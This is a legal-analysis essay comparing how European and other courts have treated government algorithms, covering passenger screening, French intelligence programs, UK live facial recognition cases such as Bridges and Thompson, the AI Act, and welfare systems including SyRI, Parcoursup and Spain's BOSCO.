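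In *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the directive's powers must be limited to what is strictly necessary. For example, member states may not screen all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

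The judges restricted self-learning systems through their interpretation of the word "pre-determined". They held that requiring pre-determined criteria "precludes the use of artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". They also pointed to opacity. An officer has to review every match by hand, and this check is of little use if nobody can understand why the program flagged the passenger. The passenger would also struggle to challenge the result in court.

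The words about human intervention or review make the bar narrower than it first appears. The article *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. But engineers train many machine-learning models on past data and freeze the weights before deployment, so the models do not change in use. An agency could claim that such a model falls outside the bar if a person approved its weights before use. An opponent could answer that nobody can meaningfully review millions of weights, and that the worry about opacity applies equally to a frozen model. The opponent's reading fits the judges' reasons better, but the wording allows the agency's.

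The ruling concerns one directive, but others already treat it as a guide. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) calls it comprehensive guidance on large-scale predictive policing and considers its implications for the EU's planned travel authorisation system. The German judges also cited the ruling for the point that machine learning makes results hard to scrutinise, but they did not adopt its bar on machine learning.

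### French intelligence algorithms and web addresses

The dispute in France was about connection data, such as who contacted whom and when. Since 2015, French law has let intelligence services request programs that scan this data as it crosses telecom networks and look for patterns that might reveal a threat. A separate government unit runs the programs and immediately destroys everything except the records behind an alert. The services can see only those records, and only after the prime minister has authorised it on the advice of an independent oversight commission.

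The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), the French parliament's intelligence committee, counted eight such programs since 2017, six of which were still running. Designing one takes about eighteen months, and some had not produced the results the services hoped for. After looking at the settings of several programs, the committee found that they applied narrow criteria, and it rejected the common description of them as a "black box".

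A 2021 law added full web addresses to the data. These can reveal what a person was reading, and the address of a search results page often contains the search terms. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council reviewed a drug-trafficking law that extended the programs to organised crime. Jourda (2026) explains in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the Senate's law committee, that the Council may also examine an existing law when a new one amends it. The Council used this power to strike down both the extension and the use of web addresses, which had been legal for almost four years.

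In decision 2025-885 DC, the Council objected that the law allowed analysis of all data crossing the networks "de manière générale et indifférenciée" (in a general and undifferentiated way). Parliament had set no conditions on what the web addresses might reveal. The oversight commission had argued that the technique is not mass surveillance, since the services never learn what most people are doing. The immediate deletion of non-matches would also count in the law's favour under the German test. These safeguards were not enough, because both take effect only after the program has read everyone's web addresses.

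The Council's official commentary, which Jourda quotes, denies any "interdiction définitive" (permanent ban). It calls on the legislature to write much more precise limits itself, because relying on the oversight commission is not enough. The German judges had demanded the same of Hesse and Hamburg, but they gave legislators a far more detailed list of what to specify. The French government had to infer the standard from two paragraphs and a commentary. Its bill of April 2026 would readmit three kinds of address: those leading to material about the threat, those there is serious reason to believe are being used to further it, and those whose technical form reveals a targeted attack.

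### Whether a flat bar or a sliding scale guides officials better

The Luxembourg court bars passenger-screening units from using software that changes its own criteria without supervision. An official buying software for such a unit can usually apply this rule without a lawyer. The rule applies however grave the threat, because a grave threat does not make an opaque program easier to check.

A flat bar addresses only the feature it names. A fixed program with crude rules about nationality or travel routes could do more damage than a self-learning one that officers check carefully, but the bar alone would stop only the self-learning program. The sliding scale covers both kinds of program, and future ones, because it considers the software's effects on people as well as its type.

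Yet the German case offers good evidence that officials struggle to apply open standards. Hesse's data protection officer first wrote that ordinary purpose limits did not apply to the case management data, and the federal officer agreed. At the hearing, Hesse's officer and the interior ministry both said that the limits did apply. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that the state's analysis power might be exempt from purpose limitation altogether. Both states' laws required police to label data by origin, with broad exceptions, and everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not doing so. If specialists disagree about which limits apply, a detective is unlikely to be able to balance severity against threat.

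The scale works better as an instruction to legislators, who have time to weigh data, methods and threats together and can turn the answer into rules that an officer can follow, such as a closed list of databases or a ban on danger ratings. The German judges set some of these rules themselves. Police may never use data from bugged homes or hacked devices, or a self-learning system, in a search they run before a danger is identifiable. Flat prohibitions are a better guide for officials, provided that someone has first used something like the scale to decide what to prohibit.

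Germany's bar on self-learning systems is conditional, unlike the Luxembourg court's. A state may let its police use such a system if the law limits its use to identifiable dangers to life or other particularly weighty interests and provides "special procedural safeguards". The complaint did not cover what those safeguards must be, so a state that wants to permit one has to judge for itself what would suffice.

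## Facial recognition and the requirement of clear law

Unlike Hesse's police platform, which searches records that officers already hold, a live facial recognition camera measures the face of everyone who walks past, almost none of whom are of interest to the police. So far, judges have spent less time on whether such a search is excessive than on the legality requirement, especially whether any rule limits whom police may look for and where they may put the cameras. The two most detailed rulings come from England, and neither is from an apex court.

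### How a camera matches a face

Police begin with a watchlist, a set of photographs, many taken in custody, of people they want to find. Software measures the features of each face and turns them into a set of numbers called a biometric template. During a deployment, the software picks out each face in the live video, makes a template of it and scores its similarity to every template on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold the police have set, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If there is no alert, the British systems delete the passer-by's template at once.

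A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. Suppose 20,000 shoppers pass a camera and ten of them are on the list. With a low threshold, the software might find nine of the ten and also flag 40 people who aren't on it. With a higher threshold, it might find seven and wrongly flag one person. Officers usually discover a false alert when they talk to the person, but nobody learns about the three wanted people who walked past. Police statistics therefore include false alerts but not missed matches.

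Longer watchlists also produce more false matches, because every extra name is another chance of an accidental resemblance. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software of London's Metropolitan Police in 2023. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the software wrongly matched one face in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. Those tests used a threshold of 0.6, which the force has since raised to 0.64.

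### South Wales and the missing rules on "who" and "where"

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes a practice that rests on each force's own rules. People who object can ask a court to test those rules against the European Convention on Human Rights, which British judges apply under the Human Rights Act 1998.

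The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. That court sits one level below the UK Supreme Court, and neither side appealed. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said that the force's facial recognition cameras had scanned him on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force used the cameras about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

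Nobody disputed the police's power to use the cameras on appeal. English common law lets officers gather information to prevent crime, provided they avoid physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints. The judges also accepted that a force's published policy can count as "law" under Article 8. The German and French constitutional courts demand much more, because they expect parliament itself to write the limits on a comparable power.

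A more intrusive technique requires a more precise policy. The judges considered facial recognition less intrusive than keeping a person's fingerprints and DNA, but more intrusive than keeping notes on what someone did at public demonstrations. It needed tighter rules than ordinary street cameras because the technology was new, it processed sensitive data automatically, and nearly all the people it scanned were of no interest to the police.

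South Wales Police had no adequate rule on who could go on a watchlist. Its documents named suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the judges found objective enough, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone. The documents gave even less guidance on location. They listed events where the force had used the technology, from large concerts to indoor arenas, but did not limit where it could be used in future. The judges suggested that a good rule on who could be listed might largely settle the question of location, because police would normally go where they had reason to expect those people. They declined to write the policy themselves, but they regarded the instant deletion of unmatched faces as crucial and hoped that the force would make it a requirement.

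The challenge also succeeded on two statutory grounds. Data protection law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights before using the cameras, and its assessment assumed that their use would comply with Article 8. The assessment failed because the judges found that it did not comply.

The other statutory ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider, before and while they act, whether their actions might discriminate. A police officer had examined 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no sign of bias. The judges pointed out that he could not know the race or sex of everyone who had passed without an alert, so he had nothing to compare the alerts with. The system instantly deleted those people's data to protect their privacy, so the evidence needed to test for bias on the street no longer existed. The manufacturer would not release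 details of the faces used to train the software. The judges accepted that this might be commercially understandable, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself that the software was not biased. Having an officer check each alert was not enough, because people also misidentify faces.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The court called the effect on him negligible and held that a negligible effect does not become weightier because thousands of others experience it too, since the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication". The German constitutional judges, by contrast, count the number of uninvolved people in a search towards its severity. The English judges wrote that it might be right to weigh the effect on everybody in a challenge to a general policy, but Bridges had complained about two particular days.

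The court declared the deployments unlawful and, as the parties had agreed, ordered nothing else. South Wales Police could use the cameras again once it had corrected its documents.

### London's policy and a narrow challenge

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of street violence, for his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly committing a serious assault on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He eventually convinced them of his identity with a photograph of his passport on his phone.

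Thompson sued in May 2024 together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force was already reviewing its policy and published a new one that September. It then paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy, so no court ruled on whether the policy behind the stop was lawful. On 21 April 2026 a two-judge panel of the High Court, known as a Divisional Court, ruled only on the new policy.

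The new policy allows the cameras in three situations:

- at a hotspot for crime or missing persons;
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat;
- at a place where specific intelligence suggests a person eligible for the watchlist will be.

A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in it, is in the top quarter for the local police command. The force finds hotspots by dividing London into a grid of hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime. The watchlist for a hotspot may include local people suspected of the kinds of crime typical of the area, suspects in serious crimes, anyone wanted by the courts, and some offenders under court orders. An authorising officer must also decide in writing that each deployment is proportionate, and under the policy, officers must not treat an alert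 by itself as sufficient grounds for arrest.

The claimants argued that the rule on location hardly restricts anyone, because hotspots cover so much of the city. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that the police could put cameras in 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent counting only roads, tracks and paths. The force's own figure was 7.6 per cent, which excluded rivers, private buildings and other places where cameras could not go. The definition of a hotspot may explain part of the gap. It includes both the top quarter for crime and the top quarter for rising crime, which may be different streets, so hotspots could cover 25 to 50 per cent of a district, not counting access routes.

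The judges thought the percentages irrelevant and refused to admit the expert's reports. They applied the UK Supreme Court's test from *In re Gallagher* (2019), under which a power fails the legality requirement if its scope depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it". How much of a city a rule covers does not determine whether it binds the officers who use it. Whether the police may scan too many places is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had told the court they were not raising.

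That reasoning is faithful to the test, but it makes the test fairly easy to pass, because a force can satisfy it by writing down broad categories and following them. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* calls the judgment "a practical roadmap" for organisations that want to use such surveillance lawfully.

The judgment is weaker on who can be put on a watchlist. The claimants complained that a watchlist can include people with no connection to the place where the cameras are, such as anyone wanted by the courts. Holgate and Farbey answered that extra names make no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. Extra names do not affect the scan, since the software measures every face anyway, but they do raise the risk of being stopped by mistake. In the laboratory figures the judges cite elsewhere, false matches rise tenfold when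 the list is ten times longer.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, asked the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020. The judges replied that the technology had not changed significantly. The software works in much the same way, but police now use it on a larger scale. South Wales Police used watchlists of 400 to 800 people. From September 2024 to May 2025, the Metropolitan Police's watchlists averaged 15,537 people, and its 130 deployments scanned about 1.7 million faces. Under the Court of Appeal's rule against multiplication, that growth had little legal weight.

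Several questions remain open because of how the claimants argued the case. Nobody asked whether the scheme is proportionate for London as a whole, although the Court of Appeal had said that in a challenge to a general policy, like this one, it might be right to count the effect on everyone. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, and the judges found their discrimination argument "faintly asserted". Police records suggested that the same list had been used in more than one place, but the claimants did not include this in their written claim. The judges also refused to consider permanent cameras, then being tested in Croydon, south London, because that "would involve speculation".

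SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the Metropolitan Police would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported in October that permanent cameras on Oxford Street would start in December. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, defended the expansion, saying that policing "will fail" unless it is allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

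By May 2026 Thompson had said that he intended to appeal, according to the legal scholar William Page on the law blog Inforrm. The Court of Appeal could then decide whether the 2024 policy meets the standard that the court set in *Bridges*. It would still not consider proportionality unless it let the claimants widen their case. The government closed a consultation on police use of biometrics in February 2026, so legislation might come first. Ball describes the alternative as a stand-off in which judges leave the wider questions to parliament, parliament does not take them up, and police keep using the cameras.

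### What the police figures can show

The Metropolitan Police reported 173 arrests in the six-month Croydon trial, about one for every 2,700 of the more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras. Those arrested included a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years and a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence.

These figures are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but poor evidence of how much the cameras add to other policing. The figures do not measure how many of the 173 the police would have caught anyway, how many were later convicted, or what the same officers could have done with the time. The 470,000 figure probably counts passes rather than individuals, because a system that deletes each template immediately cannot recognise a commuter who returns the next day.

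The force has recorded few false alerts. From January to 10 September 2024 it recorded one for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of all alerts were false, compared with 72 per cent in the South Wales sample. For the rest of 2024 it recorded 453 alerts, none of them false. From January to 10 October 2025 it recorded 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. The people in the other eight cases therefore had experiences broadly similar to Thompson's, though perhaps less unpleasant.

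The threshold was still 0.6 for most of the period from January to 10 September 2024. Yet the false match rate on the street was several times lower than in the laboratory test, which found one false match in 6,000 with a shorter watchlist than the force often uses. Holgate and Farbey do not explain the difference. The street figure depends on officers recognising and recording each mistake, whereas laboratory testers know who everyone is.

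The figures are weakest on race. Thompson, who is Black, feared that the police would deploy the cameras disproportionately in areas with large Black communities. A police director told the court that the 2023 laboratory study had found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the 0.6 threshold. The claimants did not contest this, and the judges did not examine the text of the study. Twelve false alerts are too few to show whether the finding holds on the street. Even with equally accurate software, Black Londoners will face more scans and more mistaken stops if most deployments are in areas where many Black people live.

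### Two apex courts on protest and crowds

*Glukhin v. Russia* was the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who faced prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him with the figure on Telegram, identified him and, a few days later, detained him in the metro. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

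Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the police had used it, since nothing else explained how officers had identified him so quickly and the government did not deny it. This rule is useful for later claimants because a state could otherwise defeat such complaints by keeping no records.

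The judges strongly doubted that Russian law met the legality requirement. It allowed police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", without limiting the situations, purposes or people concerned. But the judges assumed that the law might meet the requirement and found a violation because the measure was not necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody. Using the technology against a peaceful protester was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

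The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022, so the judgment matters mainly for the remaining member states, including the United Kingdom. It gives an English claimant a better argument on necessity than on clarity, because a police force with a clear published policy could still lose if it used the cameras to find someone like Glukhin. The London judges did not discuss the case because necessity was not in dispute before them. The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to police a far-right rally in May 2026. Its policy requires officers to consider whether the cameras will deter people from protesting, but does not forbid using them at protests.

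France's Constitutional Council, also an apex court, reviewed the 2023 Olympics law, which avoided the problem of whom to look for by allowing video software to look only for certain types of incident. The law barred facial recognition, any other use of biometric data and any link to other personal files. A later decree listed eight types of incident, including fires, abandoned objects, dense crowds and people who have fallen.

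The judges still treated this as a serious interference with privacy. Automated analysis of every image greatly increases what the state can extract from cameras it already has, so parliament had to provide specific safeguards. The judges found the safeguards sufficient because the law covered only events exposed to a risk of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, required a prefect to authorise each use for a limited time, and did not let an alert by itself justify a decision about anybody. They accepted software that had learned from data because people had to stay in control of its development and operation.

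The Conseil constitutionnel approved the article with one reservation. The law said that the prefect "may" end an authorisation, and the judges read this as a duty to end it as soon as the conditions that justified it no longer hold. This minor instance of reading down has a large practical effect, because a scheme for exceptional events could otherwise continue after the danger had passed. In 2025 the Conseil struck down, on procedural grounds, a first attempt to prolong the experiment.

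Campaigners objected that software that tracks how bodies move treats people as biometric objects, even if it never identifies them. The Council drew the line at identification, which gives officials a rule they can apply but may not reassure a person the software flags for lying on the pavement.

### The AI Act's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act addresses much the same issue by statute. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. The ban also covers systems with a short delay, so police cannot avoid it by processing the video a few minutes late. The exceptions are much narrower than the uses allowed by the Metropolitan Police's policy, though the Act does not bind that force because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

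| | Metropolitan Police policy, 2024 | Exceptions in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A policy the force can rewrite | An EU regulation, plus a detailed national law |
| Whom police may seek | Thousands of people in broad categories, including anyone the courts want | Particular missing people or victims of certain crimes; suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime; people behind an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat |
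| Where | Hotspots, protected sites and events, or places named in intelligence | Only as widely, and for as long, as the search for a specific person requires |
| Who approves | An officer of the same force | A judge or an independent authority, with a request within 24 hours in urgent cases |

A hotspot deployment against theft, with 15,000 names on its watchlist, would fail almost every condition in the table. The Act's list of crimes includes murder, kidnapping and armed robbery but not ordinary theft, and the offence must carry a national maximum sentence of at least four years. An officer looking for a kidnapped child could still qualify, with a judge's approval.

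Police can use the exceptions only if their member state decides to allow them and passes a law setting out how authorisations are requested, obtained and supervised. A state that does nothing keeps the full ban. In effect, EU legislators have written the legality requirement into the Act and settled the questions of "who" and "where" in advance, so that people do not have to sue after being stopped to get an answer.

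The Act is weaker on recorded images. If police run a face through a database after the event, it treats the system as high-risk instead of banning it. A judge or an administrative authority must approve such searches, except for the first identification of a suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. EU legislators have postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. The Act also exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. The police who identified Glukhin appear to have started from photographs on Telegram, so in the EU the ban would have covered the cameras that located him in the metro but not the search that gave them his name.

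## Welfare systems and the duty to explain

A benefits agency can justify collecting personal data more easily than police can justify scanning shoppers' faces, because it must check claims somehow and applicants expect to give information about themselves. Judges have seldom barred governments from sorting or scoring claimants by computer. In some early cases, they asked whether the program's rules had a proper legal source. Later they focused on whether anyone outside the agency could check a result, a question that a French ruling had already raised in 2018.

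### Who made the program's rules

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A computer worked out each person's profile from their answers to 24 questions on subjects such as education and readiness to work. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding a job, qualified for very little. Staff could override the computer but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

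The national ombudsman challenged the scheme before Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the judges found a violation of the constitution, which requires a statute to set out what personal information the authorities may demand. Parliament had left this to a ministerial regulation. The judges did not decide whether unemployed people should be able to learn why the computer had assigned them the third profile. Parliament abolished the profiles in 2019 instead of moving the questions into a statute.

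The Arkansas Supreme Court, which has the last word on state law, had taken a similar approach in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state pays carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used their judgment to set each person's weekly hours. In 2016 the department replaced this system with an algorithm that assigned each person to a group with a fixed allowance. People whose hours fell described going without food and sitting in soiled clothes.

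State law requires an agency to announce a change of rules and invite comments, but the department's announcement had not mentioned the switch from nurses to an algorithm. The justices upheld a temporary order blocking the new system. They did not ask whether the formula allocated care sensibly, so the department could propose the same formula again with a proper announcement.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

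SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes by linking records they held separately. The rules permitted 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and health insurance. A municipality would join with bodies such as the tax authority and ask the minister for social affairs to run a project in a chosen area. A foundation then replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model, a set of indicators that together suggested fraud. Ministry staff examined the matches.

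According to OpenGlobalRights, a human-rights commentary site, the minister removed obvious errors, then reported the "high-risk" people to the participating authorities and entered their names in a register. The State did not have to tell people that it had analysed their data. A report marked a person out for investigation but did not stop their payments.

The authorities used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, in cities such as Eindhoven, Haarlem and Rotterdam. Privacy First, a Dutch foundation that took part in the lawsuit, says that SyRI's use in two neighbourhoods in south Rotterdam led to protests, and that the mayor ended the project there in 2019 because of doubts about its legal basis. It also cites a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not found a single fraudster since its introduction. The judges did not base their decision on this, though it would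 have been a strong argument that the system was unsuitable.

Several civil-society groups and two individuals, joined by the country's largest trade union federation, sued the State in The Hague District Court, a court of first instance. The Dutch constitution bars judges from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional, but they may set aside a law that conflicts with a treaty binding on all persons. The court could therefore review SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

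The judges accepted that the State may use new technology against fraud, and that fraud prevention serves the country's economic wellbeing. They left open whether the law was clear enough to meet the legality requirement and went on to consider necessity. The Hague District Court's summary of its 5 February 2020 judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, explains that a state has a "special responsibility" when it applies new technologies and must strike a fair balance between their benefits and the intrusion into private life. To decide what that balance required, the judges drew on EU data-protection principles, especially transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs).

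SyRI failed mainly on transparency. The State refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, because it feared that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour. It also maintained that SyRI compared data with fixed criteria and did not learn by itself, but the judges could not verify this and counted the secrecy against the State. They reasoned similarly about SyRI's use in poor neighbourhoods. Concentrating on these areas is not necessarily disproportionate, but the model might link fraud to low income or a migrant background, and the court could not tell whether the designers had prevented this.

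The State's worry about fraudsters has some force. If people knew that an empty-looking house triggered a visit, some would make the house look lived in. This is a reason to withhold particular indicators from the public, but it does not explain withholding them from a judge or an independent auditor. An independent check before each project might have met part of the objection, but the law did not provide for one. The judges did not specify how much disclosure would have been enough.

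The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the State announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The claimants still did not learn what was in the model. According to ESCR-Net, an international network of human-rights organisations, the judges declined to order the State to disclose the models from past projects or destroy the data collected. They also made no finding on whether SyRI had discriminated.

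The ruling does not forbid risk profiling. Rechtenadvies (2020), a Dutch legal blog, concludes that the State may use SyRI or a comparable system if it has a legal basis that satisfies Article 8. Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing. Because there was no appeal, no higher Dutch court considered the reasoning, and other district courts need not follow it. Institutions that responded to the ruling mostly did so voluntarily. The Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the employment agency began to review its fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned their own. The fund, which supports digital-rights lawsuits, also reports that the tax service shut down a fraud system, but only after the data protection authority had begun to investigate it.

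In November 2021 Slovakia's Constitutional Court ruled on eKasa, a system that connects shops' cash registers to the tax authority, and found parts of it unconstitutional. The judges also considered what the law must require before officials can use such data to assess businesses automatically. People must be able to learn that the assessment takes place, individuals must be able to contest errors, and an independent body must supervise the whole system. Independent supervision is needed as well because a person who contests one score can seldom show that a model treats a whole group unfairly. A Slovak agency cannot satisfy these requirements just by citing general data-protection law.

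### France's conditions for deciding by algorithm

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council addressed the duty to explain when it reviewed a law allowing the administration to make decisions by algorithm alone, before anyone had used the power. Opposition senators argued that officials would give up their own judgment, and that the administration might not know the rules behind decisions made by self-learning programs.

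In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the judges upheld the law because an official has to define the rules and criteria in advance, and those rules must come from existing law. They listed three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request.
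- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and the officials who hear the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm.
- The program may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

Under the first condition, an agency may not decide by algorithm alone if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a secret that French law protects. Protected secrets include those that help the authorities prevent offences, so an agency with SyRI's reasons for secrecy would have to leave the decision to its staff. The third condition would rule out fully automated decisions on disability benefits, since nobody can assess such a claim without health data.

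The Council then dealt with self-learning systems. The official responsible must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, to be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that official's control and validation.

The French restriction came four years before the Court of Justice restricted self-learning systems in passenger screening, and its wording leaves the same doubt about whether it covers models that no longer change in use. But the French judges derived it from the duty to explain, which applies to every algorithm, whether or not it is still learning. An agency that could not explain in detail why a neural network that no longer learns had refused a claimant would breach that duty, whatever its staff had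 validated.

However, the conditions leave a large gap because they apply only to decisions that rest *solely* on an algorithm. If an official reads a score and signs the letter, they no longer apply. They probably would not have covered SyRI either, since its reports led to investigations rather than directly to decisions.

### University places and the secrecy of committees

In 2020, the Council considered partly automated decisions in a case about university admissions. Like welfare benefits, places at popular universities are scarce, and the state allocates them among many applicants by published criteria.

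From 2011 a national program called APB assigned places on oversubscribed courses that were not allowed to select by merit. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), it ranked applicants by school district, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties by lottery. In 2017 the data protection authority gave the ministry formal notice to correct several breaches. The procedure was fully automated, which the law prohibited at the time, and applicants who objected received a standard letter that did not mention the algorithm.

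Parliament replaced APB in 2018 with a platform called Parcoursup. A committee at each university now ranks applicants for oversubscribed courses, and a national algorithm uses these rankings, along with quotas such as a minimum share of scholarship holders, to decide the order of the offers. The law makes the national algorithm's source code public. Committees may also use their own software to help rank applicants, but parliament restricted disclosure about this software. Only rejected applicants could ask about the criteria, and only after the decision, while the national students' union, UNEF, wanted access to the algorithms themselves.

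Article 15 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 entitles society to ask public officials to account for their administration. In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), the Conseil constitutionnel held that this article guarantees a right of access to administrative documents, which parliament may limit only for good reasons and in proportion to them.

The judges accepted the secrecy of the committees' deliberations as a good reason for the restriction, because it protects the committees' independence. The restriction was easier to justify because universities did not have to use an algorithm, and a committee and then the head of the institution had to assess each application on its merits. Applicants could also read the general criteria before applying, and rejected applicants could learn how the university had weighted those criteria.

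Yet nobody else could find out which criteria universities had actually used, even after admissions had closed. The judges considered this disproportionate and read the provision down. After the admissions procedure, each university must publish a report that sets out its criteria and the extent to which it used algorithms, while protecting applicants' privacy.

The students' union therefore won a report but not the code. In July 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that universities' reports met the requirement and that universities did not have to publish their algorithms or source code, according to an Assemblée nationale document.

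The reasoning depends on committees really deliberating. Suppose software ranks 5,000 applications and a committee moves 40 of them. Secrecy would then protect the committee's judgment in 40 cases while hiding the formula that decided the other 4,960. The duty to state the extent of algorithmic processing could reveal how much the formula decided, but a university that writes only that it "used a decision aid" would tell the public almost nothing.

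### BOSCO and access to the source code

Spain's Supreme Court went further in the case of BOSCO, the electricity-discount program. The discount cuts the energy charge on the regulated tariff by 35 per cent for vulnerable consumers and by 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones. Eligibility depends on income, household size and circumstances such as disability or gender-based violence, but large families and some pensioners qualify whatever their income.

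A household applies to an electricity supplier, which enters the household's details in BOSCO. The program checks them against official records and reports that the household meets the requirements, that it does not, or that the check was impossible. The supplier must act on the result. The program gives no reasons unless the check was impossible, because the supplier does not need to know a customer's income or history of violence. This protects privacy but makes errors harder to find, as did the deletion of face templates in South Wales.

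Civio already had the technical specification and the test cases, and two lower courts agreed with the ministry that Civio did not also need the source code. In their view, BOSCO was only a tool and the law decided who qualified, so a household that disagreed with the program's result could still prove that it met the legal requirements.

Access to the code might reveal errors that the specification and tests miss. Suppose a household qualifies with an income of up to 20,000 euros, and the limit rises by 4,000 euros if any member is disabled, but a programmer mistakenly raises it only when the applicant is disabled. The specification would still record that the program adjusts the limit for disability, and a test with a disabled applicant would give the right answer. Someone reading the code could find the mistake quickly, while anyone else would find it only if a test happened to include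 a disabled member other than the applicant, such as a child.

The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) is Spain's highest court except on constitutional guarantees. In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), dated 11 September, it rejected the view that BOSCO was merely a tool, because BOSCO's answer determined whether a household got the discount. The judges worried that households given no reasons would struggle to complain, and that an automated system would repeat its mistakes in every similar case. Civio believed it had found such mistakes, for example in applications from widows.

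#### Copyright and security

The first of the State's two main objections was copyright. The judges agreed that the State owned the copyright and rejected Civio's argument that the code was an official text, like a regulation, and so exempt. Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But Spain's transparency law requires officials to weigh each exception against the public interest in disclosure, so an exception alone does not justify refusal.

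The judges gave the copyright little weight because copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and a ministry that writes a program to carry out a public task is not competing in a market. The State could reduce the remaining risk by making Civio promise confidentiality or limited use. This reasoning would be weaker for a program that an agency licensed from a company, as many fraud and risk-scoring systems are, because the company has a commercial interest in it.

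The second objection was security. An official in charge of the ministry's computer systems had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security data. The National Cryptologic Centre, Spain's authority on information security, had written that disclosure makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The Supreme Court had to accept the lower courts' findings of fact, but not their conclusion. The judges reasoned that if a risk common to all software were enough to justify secrecy, no agency would ever have to release code. They also reasoned that the lower court had not weighed the risk against anything.

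The judges then weighed the security risk against the public interest themselves. They considered the risk poorly specified and confined to one narrow function, while the public had a strong interest in checking a program that distributes a social right. They added that openness can improve security, since a ministry that expects scrutiny will take more care and outsiders can report flaws. They cited the example of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

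This is the less convincing half of the judgment. Radar COVID did not query tax records or registers of victims of violence, and it is unclear how a general point about openness addresses an official's specific warning about connected databases. The judges suggested confidentiality conditions only in connection with copyright, and their order to hand over the code contains none. Still, the State had to show a concrete danger, and the danger it described was mostly general.

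#### A constitutional right that is not a fundamental right

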